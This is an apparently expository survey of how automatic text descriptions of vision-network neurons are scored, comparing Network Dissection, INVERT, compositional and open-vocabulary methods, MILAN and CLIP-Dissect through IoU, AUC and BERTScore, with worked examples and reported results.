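# Evaluating open-vocabulary descriptions of neurons in vision networks

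## Neuron descriptions and what it means to score one

An image-recognition network turns a photograph into an answer such as "coffee mug" by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is the number it gives for a particular image. Neurons learn their behaviour as training adjusts the whole network towards correct final answers, and sometimes what a neuron responds to is easy to name. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports a neuron that activates strongly on airplanes in a network trained only to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with no label for airplanes.

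A network can have thousands of neurons, too many to comfortably inspect by eye, so researchers have written programs to describe them. Such a program, called a description method, takes a neuron and returns a text, such as "striped fur", that should state what makes the neuron activate. Papers also call this text an explanation, a label or a concept. Some neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) examined 128 neurons of a scene network and judged that 31% activated for at least some unrelated things. A method may return a fluent text for a neuron like that, but the fluency is no evidence that the text is right.

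### Recording what a neuron does

This work began with convolutional networks, where a "neuron" is strictly a channel, one small filter that the network applies at every position of the image. Each image produces a grid of values called the activation map. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) and *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), a framework that scores descriptions with the help of generated images, both average this map into one number per image. Averaging discards location, so a channel that fires strongly on one small patch can get the same number as one that fires weakly over the whole image. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead keeps the map, enlarges it to the size of the image and compares it with annotations pixel by pixel.

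The images on which a researcher records these numbers form the probing dataset. It can differ from the network's training data, and many methods don't need it to be labeled. Running the network on every probing image and recording the neuron's value for each one gives the activation vector, a list with one entry per image. All the information a score uses about the neuron comes from this vector or its pixel-by-pixel counterpart. If the probing dataset has no submarines, a neuron that responds to submarines will look inactive, or will seem to respond to whatever in the dataset resembles a submarine.

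Activation is a matter of degree, so calling a neuron "active" requires a cutoff. Bau and colleagues set the cutoff so that a unit exceeds it at only 0.5% of all image positions. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) uses the 99th percentile and represents each neuron by just 15 images, with the active regions marked. These choices are conventions, and a different cutoff can change which description looks best.

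### What a description claims

For Mu and Andreas, a good description picks out the same inputs that activate the neuron. This means that images that fit the text activate the neuron, and images that do not fit it don't. Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron that activates on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass without animals nearby. The word "grass" fits everything that activates this neuron, but it is a poor description because it also fits a great deal of grass that does not activate it.

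Kopf and colleagues start from a weaker requirement. They assume that a good description tells a human about an input that strongly activates the neuron. "Grass beside a cow" would meet that requirement for the neuron above even if grass beside a sheep worked equally well. A narrow description like this can be useful, but a score based on the weaker requirement will not penalize omissions that a score based on the two-sided claim will. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) require more in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, which introduced the NeuronEval framework for comparing scores. They argue that a description should approximate the function from input to activation in terms a human can read, and so should tell which inputs produce a high activation and which do not.

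All of this concerns which inputs activate a neuron, which is a separate question from how the neuron affects the network's output. A neuron may activate on snow even though the network's output barely depends on that neuron. Measuring that effect requires intervening on the network, as Bau and colleagues did in 2020 when they switched off units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and measured how much worse the network then recognised ski resorts. Oikarinen and colleagues call descriptions of what activates a neuron input-based and descriptions of its downstream effect output-based. They limit their framework to input-based descriptions, which include most existing ones.

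### Fixed labels, formulas and free text

The earliest automatic descriptions were labels from a fixed set. Network Dissection takes its labels from Broden, a collection of images that Bau and colleagues assembled from several existing datasets. Most of the images are annotated down to the pixel. The categories include 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures and 11 colours. One pixel can have several labels, so a dark pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method can return only labels in Broden. Bau and colleagues note that a neuron matching a concept absent from Broden will score badly, however clear the concept may be to a human.

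Compositional descriptions join the same labels with AND, OR and NOT. Mu and Andreas describe one neuron as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which no single label could express. The existing annotations are still enough, because a program can work out the region for a formula from the regions for its parts. But the available labels limit what a formula can describe. They describe another neuron as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These objects all have vertical rails, which the neuron seems to detect but Broden has no label for.

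Open-vocabulary descriptions are not limited to concepts annotated in a dataset. MILAN, the method of Hernandez and colleagues, uses a captioning model trained on human descriptions of image regions to generate phrases such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". CLIP-Dissect instead picks the best word from a list, by default 20,000 common English words, using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a text match.

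It is debatable whether choosing from a list counts as "open-vocabulary", and the literature uses the term inconsistently. Kopf and colleagues class CLIP-Dissect as open-vocabulary in their overview table, together with MILAN. In their appendix, however, they say that its descriptions come from a concept set, and they group it with Network Dissection under individual concepts rather than with MILAN under open-ended language. Both classifications have some merit. CLIP-Dissect cannot compose a sentence, but Oikarinen and Weng stress that its word list and its probing images are independent of each other, so a user can swap in any list without annotating images. This independence matters more for evaluation than the length of the text, and "open-vocabulary" is best read as covering both free sentences and choices from a very large list.

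The types can also overlap. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) build descriptions that are both compositional and open-vocabulary, using AND, OR and NOT to combine any concepts the user types in. A segmentation model, which divides a picture into regions and names them, labels the pixels that show each concept, so no person annotates the images.

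### Who decides which images fit

Testing a description requires knowing which images it applies to. For a fixed label such as "cat", annotators have already marked those images. No such annotations exist for an open-vocabulary description like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", so a person or a model has to judge every image, or the evaluation method has to work without those judgments.

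Researchers have tested neuron descriptions in different ways. Oikarinen and Weng used the network's last layer, where each neuron stands for one class, and measured how close their descriptions came to the class names. Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with ones that people had written for the same neurons. For FALCON, a method that draws on a large collection of image captions, crowd workers chose the best description from those produced by several methods. We can't tell from a score on one of these tests how a method would do on another. Kopf and colleagues proposed CoSy to provide a common measure. It generates images from a description and checks whether the neuron activates on them.

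Researchers still have no standard way to score descriptions. *LINE* (2026) reports CoSy scores, while *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) compares descriptions with class names in the final layer and uses mean Activation Rate for the layer before it, where no class names exist. Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed evaluations from 19 studies of vision and language networks and found that each study typically used only one or two measures, with little or no argument for the choice.

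### The measures

Oikarinen and colleagues bring this variety into a common form by pairing the activation vector with a concept vector, which records whether or how strongly the description applies to each probing image. Its entries may come from annotations, the share of human raters who say that the text fits, a model's estimate, or the prompt that produced a generated image. A score measures how well the two vectors agree. The choice of measure and the source of the concept vector are separate decisions, and a poor result can come from either.

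Four of the common measures treat both lists as yes-or-no. The neuron usually counts as active on a fixed fraction of the images, say the 5% with its highest activations. The description counts as applying to an image if the image's entry is 0.5 or more. Let A be the number of images on which the neuron is active, C the number to which the description applies, and B the number for which both are true.

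Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description:

recall = B / A

Precision is the share of fitting images that activate the neuron:

precision = B / C

Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the cases where both are present by the cases where at least one is:

IoU = B / (A + C − B)

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which works out as

F1 = 2B / (A + C)

F1 and IoU carry the same information, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). If one description has a higher IoU than another, it also has a higher F1.

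The remaining two measures use the actual size of the activations. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a simple reading: take one image that shows the concept and one that does not, both at random, and ask how likely it is that the one with the concept activates the neuron more. With n probing images there are C × (n − C) such pairs. If the image with the concept wins W of them and ties in T, then

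AUC = (W + T/2) / (C × (n − C))

A value of 0.5 is what chance would give and 1 means that the concept images always win. (Kopf and colleagues use a variant that gives no credit for ties.)

Pearson correlation asks whether the two lists rise and fall together. Writing aᵢ and cᵢ for the entries for image i, and mean(a) and mean(c) for the averages of the lists,

r = Σ (aᵢ − mean(a)) (cᵢ − mean(c)) / √( Σ (aᵢ − mean(a))² × Σ (cᵢ − mean(c))² )

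Correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Unlike the other five measures, it can use graded values for both the description's fit to an image and the neuron's activation, so a description that partly fits an image can match a moderate activation.

Description methods use some of these same quantities to choose their texts. Network Dissection returns the label with the highest IoU, and INVERT, a later method that builds formulas from labelled images, looks for a high AUC. Scoring descriptions by IoU therefore favours a method that searched for the highest IoU.

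### A neuron for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy case to show how the measures differ. The probing dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates only on the two dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet". The candidate descriptions are "dog", "cat", "pet" and "animal".

"Animal" fits all six images, including the three that activate the neuron, so its recall is 3/3 but its precision is only 3/6. "Dog" fits two images, both of which activate the neuron, so its precision is 2/2 but its recall is 2/3. "Cat" fits only one image, which also activates the neuron, so its precision is 1/1. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1.

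AUC and correlation cannot handle "animal" here, because they need at least one image without the concept and every image shows an animal. Suppose, going beyond the original example, that the dataset also holds 94 landscapes with no animals in them, all of which leave the neuron silent. Recall, precision, IoU and F1 stay exactly as they were, since none of them counts images where neuron and concept are both absent. All six measures can now stand side by side:

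| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.81 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.57 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

In the AUC column, "cat" scores about 0.99 even though it misses two of the three images that activate the neuron. The single cat picture activates the neuron more strongly than all 94 landscapes, the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, and its ties with the two dogs barely lower the score because they are only two of 99 comparisons. The rarer the concept, the more easily AUC overlooks what a description leaves out, a weakness that Oikarinen and colleagues also found in systematic tests. Recall has the opposite weakness. It doesn't penalize a description for being too broad, so "a picture" would get a perfect score no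 matter how many landscapes were included.

One practical advantage of recall is that it requires judgements only on the images that activate the neuron, perhaps a few dozen. The other measures also require information about the rest of the dataset. This difference determines which measures are affordable with paid human raters.

### The same ratio under different names

The meanings of recall and precision are reversed in some papers. The definitions above follow Oikarinen and colleagues, who treat the neuron's behaviour as the truth and the description as a prediction of it. One can equally treat the concept as the truth and the neuron as a detector for it, which swaps recall and precision. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) did this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They showed workers the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, asked for the common theme, and reported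 the share of images that fitted it as the unit's precision, which is recall in the NeuronEval convention.

Some papers use other names for recall and precision. La Rosa and Gilpin report Activation Coverage, the percentage of a neuron's activations that fall inside the labelled regions, which is recall counted in pixels. Their Detection Accuracy, the percentage of the labelled area that falls within the neuron's active range, corresponds to precision. The name AUC is also ambiguous. The version defined above takes the concept as the truth, and Oikarinen and colleagues call it "Inverse AUC" to distinguish it from the version with the roles swapped. IoU, F1 and Pearson correlation are the same whichever list is taken as the truth. For the others, it is safer to go by the denominator than by the name. A measure that divides by the number of activating images cannot detect that a description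 is too broad, while one that divides by the number of images fitting the description cannot detect that it is too narrow.

### Why a wrong description matters

People use neuron descriptions to audit and edit models. Hernandez and colleagues used theirs to look for neurons sensitive to human faces in networks trained on images with blurred faces. They also used them to find neurons that responded to written text in images, where the text happened to correlate with certain classes, and deleted those neurons to make the classifier more robust. If the descriptions were wrong, an auditor would miss a face neuron described as "round objects", and someone editing the network would delete a neuron wrongly labeled "text".

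A label with this kind of error can still get an acceptable score. For one neuron in a scene network, Network Dissection returned the label "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, just above the 0.04 that Bau and colleagues required before calling a unit a detector. Mu and Andreas extended the formula for the same neuron to ten terms, which raised the IoU to 0.17. The longer formula included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and badminton courts, and excluded football fields. They concluded that the neuron detects sports fields in general, whereas someone relying on the first label would have expected it not to respond to tennis courts.

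## Overlap with labelled images in Network Dissection and INVERT

The label "bullring" and its IoU of 0.05 came from Network Dissection. Bau and colleagues designed the method to measure how interpretable a whole network is by counting the distinct concepts its units match. To get that count, they gave each unit a label and a score for the match. Using that score to judge the label is a different task, because a low IoU can mean that the label is wrong, that the unit has no clear meaning, or that the right label was not on the list.

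### Scoring a unit against Broden

Broden combines five existing datasets: ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positional distinctions such as "left", and kept only labels with at least 10 images. On average, a scene label has 38 images, an object-part label has 854, and a colour label has 59,250, because a program assigns a colour name to every pixel. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

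The method treats each unit as a crude tool for outlining one concept in a photograph. For a single unit, it goes like this:

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and store the unit's activation map for each.
2. Pool the values from every position of every map and find the threshold T that only 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations, filling in the new pixels by interpolating between neighbouring values.
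4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T. This gives a binary mask M(x) for each image x.
5. Take a concept c, whose annotated pixels in image x form the mask L(x), and compute

 IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

 where both sums run over images and |·| counts pixels.
6. Repeat step 5 for all 1,197 concepts and keep the one with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept.

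The sums in step 5 include only images that have some label in the same category as the concept being scored, so a photograph that nobody annotated for textures does not count against a texture.

Adding up pixels across images before dividing gives large regions more weight. Suppose a concept covers 1,000 pixels in one image and 50 in another, and the unit marks 100 of the 1,000, all of the 50, and no other pixels. The IoU is 150/1,050, or 0.14, whereas averaging the two images' scores would give 0.55.

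Such low scores count as success because the unit's mask covers only about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 5% of them, even a unit that fires on nothing else can reach an IoU of at most 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. If the concept covers more than 12.5%, the unit cannot get above 0.04. These figures are rough because the sums in the IoU formula leave out some images. An IoU of 0.05 could therefore belong to a poor label, or to a good label for a concept that covers many pixels.

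The cut-off of 0.04 is a convention. Bau and colleagues report that other values change the number of detectors in every network but leave the order of the networks stable. They also replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of those units, chosen so that the layer kept exactly the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Real units therefore match Broden's concepts far better than random mixtures do, although some mixtures still passed the cut-off.

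Bau and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge the labels, because none of this tests whether they are right. The workers saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. The comparison covered only units for which raters had already accepted a label written by a person. In the last convolutional layer, where Network Dissection did best, the workers accepted its highest-IoU label for 71% of these units and the human label for 91%. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attribute to the small number of colours and textures in Broden.

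### Longer formulas

Mu and Andreas kept the masks and the IoU but expanded the candidates from single labels to formulas. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene network, using 1,105 concepts. Joining three of these with AND, OR or AND NOT gives about twelve billion formulas, counting different orders separately. That is too many to score, so they used beam search, which starts from the single labels and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then joins each of the ten to every concept, scores the results, and again keeps the best ten. Each round requires about 33,000 scores, and the search stops when the formulas reach a maximum length.

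Beam search can miss the best formula, since a good three-term formula may grow out of a two-term one that did not make the top ten. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, sped up the search with an estimate that never falls below a formula's true IoU. This lets the program safely skip formulas that cannot score high enough, but it guarantees the best result only within the beam. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that is certain to find the formula with the highest IoU.

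In Mu and Andreas's experiment, the mean IoU was 0.059 with single labels, which amounts to Network Dissection, and 0.099 with up to ten terms, a gain of 68%. Allowing more than ten terms added little. Some of this gain was bound to happen because ten terms is a maximum, so the search still includes shorter formulas and the best score has no reason to fall as the limit rises. We cannot tell from the IoU alone whether the extra terms describe the neuron or merely fit stray pixels in these particular images.

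Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. In 50 of these, the words in the formula were related in meaning, as with different kinds of tower. In another 28, the images had something visible in common but the words did not, as in the "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" formula. A reader who can't see the images may learn nothing from such a formula, even if its IoU is good. The remaining 10 of the 88 were narrower versions of a single concept.

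They also compared IoU with the network's accuracy, which the search had not used. The better a unit's formula matched it, the more often the scene network was right when that unit was active (a correlation of 0.31). In a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the same correlation was −0.60, apparently because the units that were easiest to describe had learned unreliable shortcuts. A description can be accurate even if the unit doesn't help the network, so the network's accuracy is a poor test of descriptions.

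### INVERT

Masks take a lot of work to draw, and they make sense only for units that have an activation map. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf et al., 2023) introduced INVERT, which doesn't use masks. It needs one activation per image, usually the average of the map, and the labels that apply to the whole image. It uses AUC instead of IoU, and AUC compares images in pairs.

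Bykov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Each class has 50 images, so the AUC for one class is computed from 50 × 49,950, or about 2.5 million, pairs. They added 473 broader categories, such as "truck", from the dictionary WordNet. INVERT builds formulas by beam search, as Mu and Andreas did, and returns the one with the highest AUC. It runs faster than theirs because it combines one yes-or-no value per image, not one per pixel.

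Without a constraint, this search tends to return a single narrow class. Bykov and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum share of images that a formula must cover. For one example neuron, which responds to large vehicles, the formula "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" has an AUC of 0.96 and covers 0.3% of the images. With a minimum of 0.5%, INVERT returns recreational vehicles and trucks other than pickups, with an AUC of 0.92. With a minimum of 1%, it returns public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and the AUC drops to 0.82. Bykov and colleagues call this a trade-off between simplicity and precision. It also means that the user decides how broad the description should be when choosing the minimum, because the AUC does not determine this.

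INVERT also comes with a test of statistical significance. Bykov and colleagues were worried that the small positive IoUs typical of Network Dissection might be flukes. AUC has the advantage that it is a rescaled version of a standard statistic, the Mann–Whitney U, whose behaviour under pure chance is known. If a concept had nothing to do with the neuron, its AUC would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

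√( (n + 1) / (12 × C × (n − C)) )

where n is the number of images and C the number that show the concept. The p-value is the probability of landing at least as far from 0.5 as the observed AUC did. In one of their examples a poor description gets a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's own descriptions of the same neuron all come in below 0.005.

This test is easy to pass, though. For one ImageNet class the standard deviation is 0.041, so an AUC of 0.58 is already significant at the usual 5% level, and a neuron with that AUC is a very weak detector. The test is also meant for a single given concept, but INVERT picks the highest-scoring of at least 1,473. For a neuron unrelated to any of them, about 74 would pass by chance. The AUCs in the vehicle example are far too high to be due to chance, but that is all the test rules out, and a wrong label can still have a real statistical connection to the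 neuron.

The more informative check used neurons with a known answer. Bykov and colleagues ran both methods on the last layer of three classifiers and counted how often each returned the class name:

| Network | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogleNet | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 19.1% | 86.9% |

The comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because these neurons have no activation map and the masks were only rectangles drawn around the objects. Network Dissection is better suited to networks that label individual pixels, and it scored about 95% on each of two such networks, against 98.8% and 95.2% for INVERT. INVERT's 73.2% on ResNet18 seems more important. The right label was on the list for every neuron, and each neuron had been trained to detect exactly that class, yet some other label had a higher AUC for more than a quarter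 of them.

### When the search score is also the grade

Network Dissection, Compositional Explanations and INVERT each use the same score to choose a description and to evaluate it. The first two use IoU, and INVERT uses AUC. The score measures how well the best available candidate fits, so a very low value is a reason to distrust the description. But it gives no information about labels that the search never considered.

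Bykov and colleagues give an example of a misleading label that INVERT produced because the probing dataset lacked the right images. INVERT labelled one neuron in ResNet18 "African chameleon". They suspected that the network had learned to recognise Chinese watermarks, which appear on some ImageNet photographs, so they added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text to the probing dataset. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron is one of the three that contribute most to the class "carton", but someone auditing the network with the original labels would have had no reason to suspect that watermarks affected how it classifies cartons. The missing images were added only because the researchers already suspected what the neuron detected.

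So using the search score as the grade depends on having annotated images for every candidate label, which free text does not come with.

### Masks for concepts that nobody annotated

La Rosa and Gilpin get the missing annotations from a segmentation model, CAT-Seg. The user divides the list of concepts into subsets by level of detail, such as bird species in one and parts of birds in another. For each subset, CAT-Seg assigns every pixel to the concept that fits it best, and the program turns the result into one binary mask per concept. Like the 2023 clustered method, the program then divides a neuron's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and finds a formula for each. It uses beam search, with a beam of five, to find the formula of at most three terms with the highest IoU. After seeing the formulas, the user can add concepts and run the program again.

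They compared this with two alternatives. One uses masks drawn by people. The other is a closed-vocabulary version, in which a segmentation model called Mask2Former can recognise only the classes of COCO, the dataset that it was trained on. The probed networks were a scene classifier with 512 neurons and a bird classifier with 2,048. These are the averages for the strongest range of activations, where Activation Coverage is recall and Detection Accuracy is precision, both counted in pixels:

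| Probed network | Source of masks | IoU | Activation Coverage | Detection Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | People | 0.070 | 0.183 | 0.137 |
| Scenes | Closed vocabulary | 0.065 | 0.213 | 0.109 |
| Scenes | Open vocabulary | 0.079 | 0.214 | 0.139 |
| Birds | People (other images) | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| Birds | Closed vocabulary | 0.029 | 0.674 | 0.033 |
| Birds | Open vocabulary | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.131 |

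For scenes, the averages are close, and they differ by much less than the IoUs vary from neuron to neuron. Each row also uses its own masks, so 0.079 against 0.070 means that the formulas overlap better with CAT-Seg's masks than the other formulas do with human masks. This does not show that they are better descriptions.

The two versions do differ on the bird network. COCO has a class for birds but none for species or plumage colours, so the closed version kept returning "bird". That word covers two thirds of the strong activations, but only 3% of the bird pixels activate the neuron strongly. In the weakest activation range, the closed version had the higher IoU, 0.388 against 0.357. La Rosa and Gilpin warn that formulas for the weakest activations are often defaults the search falls back on when nothing matches. These ranges still have the highest IoUs, so comparing IoUs between ranges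 is risky.

The bird photographs had no human-made masks of the relevant concepts, so for that row they used annotated pictures of scenes from ADE20K. Among the best-matching concepts in the strongest range were "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Both scores are far above Network Dissection's cut-off. These labels may be accurate for the scene pictures, but they don't explain how the neuron responds to birds.

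La Rosa and Gilpin also had 100 people rate formulas from 1 to 5. On the bird network, the open version scored much higher than the closed one for relevance to the task (4.30 against 2.59), but the closed version scored higher for whether the concepts appeared in the highlighted regions (3.83 against 3.32). La Rosa and Gilpin suspect that people without expertise find it hard to give "bird" a low score when every picture shows one. The raters saw different neurons for different methods, so the comparison is indirect.

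### Errors in the masks

A segmentation model makes mistakes that a careful annotator would not. On the scene images, which had both kinds of mask, the formulas from human masks and from CAT-Seg's masks shared only 56% of their concepts in the strongest range. Sometimes the model was wrong, as when it labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. More often the two sources used different names for nearly the same thing, such as "CD player" and "video player". La Rosa and Gilpin consider the outright errors easy to spot by looking at the images. That is probably true for one neuron, but checking the images for 2,048 neurons is less practical.

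Some errors arise because CAT-Seg has to assign every pixel a concept from the subset. If no concept in the list fits a pixel, CAT-Seg assigns it one that doesn't, which makes that concept's mask less accurate. Adding "background" and "other" to the list helps with some models and not with others. If "animal" and "cat" are in the same subset, a cat can be labelled as only one of them, and which one depends on the model's training. Adding a concept can also change the masks of unrelated concepts, so a user who refines the list changes the masks used for evaluation as well as the candidate concepts.

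La Rosa and Gilpin tried four other segmentation models and concluded that the quality of the results does not strictly depend on the choice of model. This seems right for the scene network, but for the bird network the average IoU in the strongest range varied from 0.042 to 0.077 across models. Part of that variation may come from the concept list, which they refined for CAT-Seg and reused for the other models.

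The vocabulary is not quite open either. These models learned from prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by the name of a thing, and they are weak on patterns and other abstract properties, which neurons often respond to. Memory also limits the vocabulary, because the model has to hold a value for every concept at every pixel. La Rosa and Gilpin wanted to test the 10,000 most common English words but found this impractical.

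## Similarity to a reference text in MILAN and CLIP-Dissect

Comparing a description with a reference text avoids having to locate the concept in the images, which scoring with masks requires. If a text already states what a neuron responds to, a program can measure how similar a new description is to it, whatever words the description uses. MILAN used reference texts from people who had looked at each neuron's images, and CLIP-Dissect used the names of the classes that the output neurons represent.

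### How people wrote the references

Hernandez and colleagues collected their references in a dataset called MILANNOTATIONS, which covers about 20,000 units from seven networks. Four of the networks were image classifiers, with AlexNet and ResNet-152 each trained once on ImageNet and once on the scene dataset Places365. Two were versions of BigGAN, which generates images, and the last was DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. Crowd workers saw the 15 images that activated a unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and summarised everything inside the highlights in one sentence. Workers were told that the regions might show several different things. Three workers described each unit, which gives about 60,000 descriptions. Workers first had to pass a short test, and they earned $0.08 per task, which took about 30 seconds.

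For one ResNet-152 neuron, the three workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three may be fair descriptions of the same 15 images, but they lead to very different predictions about a sixteenth image. The descriptions of another neuron agree much better: "objects that are in pairs", "two of the same object next to each other" and "the edge of two round things next to each other".

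### How MILAN picks its words

MILAN uses two models that learned from these annotations. A captioning model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the highlighted regions E with the text d. A language model, which learned only from the text of the annotations, estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all. MILAN looks for the text with the highest weighted pointwise mutual information, or WPMI:

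wpmi(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term rewards a text that fits the images, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises a text that people would write about many neurons. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary captioning, and at λ = 1 it tends to produce broken English because the penalty also falls on common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2.

To illustrate the penalty with made-up numbers, suppose "objects" has a probability of 0.10 given the images and 0.05 in general, while "long, thin objects" has 0.08 given the images and 0.001 in general. Captioning alone would choose "objects". With λ = 0.2, "objects" scores −2.30 + 0.60 = −1.70 and "long, thin objects" scores −2.53 + 1.38 = −1.14, so the more specific text scores higher.

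MILAN can't score every possible sentence, so it runs a beam search on the captioning model, keeps 50 candidates and ranks them by WPMI. It therefore never ranks a text to which the captioning model assigns low probability.

### Scoring MILAN with BERTScore

Two people rarely choose the same words, so counting identical words would be too strict. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed a softer comparison between a generated text and a reference. A language model such as BERT turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector that depends on the words around it. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between token i of the description and token j of the reference, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For a description of m tokens and a reference of n tokens,

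precision = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

recall = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ

and the BERTScore F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Despite the names, these quantities compare words and involve no images. Take the description "red objects" and the reference "bright red cars", and suppose that the best matches are 0.9 for "red", 0.5 between "objects" and "cars", and 0.4 for "bright". Precision is then (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70, recall is (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.60, and F1 is about 0.65.

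Hernandez and colleagues held out one network at a time, trained MILAN on the annotations for the others, and compared its output with the human text. The last column below gives the average BERTScore between the human annotations themselves:

| Held-out network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioning alone | MILAN | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
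| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The near-zero scores for Compositional Explanations are weak evidence that its formulas are wrong. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the scores partly to a smaller vocabulary and partly to the complexity of the formulas, which lowers precision. BERTScore also compares wording, and a string of labels joined by OR and AND NOT looks very little like an English sentence.

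MILAN's descriptions match the annotators' better than the annotators' match one another. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that has learned from tens of thousands of annotations will tend towards typical wording, which is close to what most people write. In these experiments, MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the human ones, and used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600. The number of references may also matter, since a description that can match any of three annotations has more chances than one that has to match only one.

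Across a wider set of training and test splits, MILAN's scores ranged from 0.27, when it was trained on BigGAN neurons and tested on classifier neurons, to 0.52, when it was trained and tested on different neurons of the same BigGAN. It labeled one neuron "noodle dishes" although the neuron's images included brass instruments. Hernandez and colleagues presented these results as a sanity check on their models, and said the results were not direct evidence that MILAN is useful or reliable.

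Later work nevertheless used the dataset as a benchmark. *DeViL* (2023), which presents another method for turning a network's features into text, reports an average BERTScore of 0.382 for its own method, 0.381 for the captioning model ClipCap, and 0.362 for MILAN. Differences this small mean little given how much the annotators disagree.

### One word for every neuron

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, found a much more serious problem. They had developed Describe-and-Dissect, which captions a neuron's strongest images and has a language model summarise the captions, and they wanted to test it on MILANNOTATIONS. They chose 103 neurons from ResNet-152 for which at least two of the three annotations were fairly similar, so these were the cleaner cases. Besides BERTScore they used the cosine similarity between whole texts,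 with vectors from CLIP's text encoder and from a sentence encoder called mpnet. They also tried describing every neuron with the single word "depictions":

| Text compared with the annotations | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| "depictions" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
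| Annotators with each other | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

Averaged over four layers, "depictions" beats every real method on all three measures. In the last of those layers, however, Describe-and-Dissect beat it by 0.0005 on CLIP similarity and 0.006 on BERTScore. The ranking of the three real methods also depends on the measure. Describe-and-Dissect is first and CLIP-Dissect last by CLIP similarity and BERTScore, but their positions are reversed by mpnet. Bai and colleagues concluded that nobody should rely on MILANNOTATIONS to compare description methods, even though their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, led the real ones on two of the three measures.

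(The BERTScores here are around 0.85, whereas Hernandez and colleagues reported around 0.35. Probably only the earlier figures use the rescaled version of BERTScore, which spreads out the narrow range of raw values. Either way, scores from the two papers are not comparable.)

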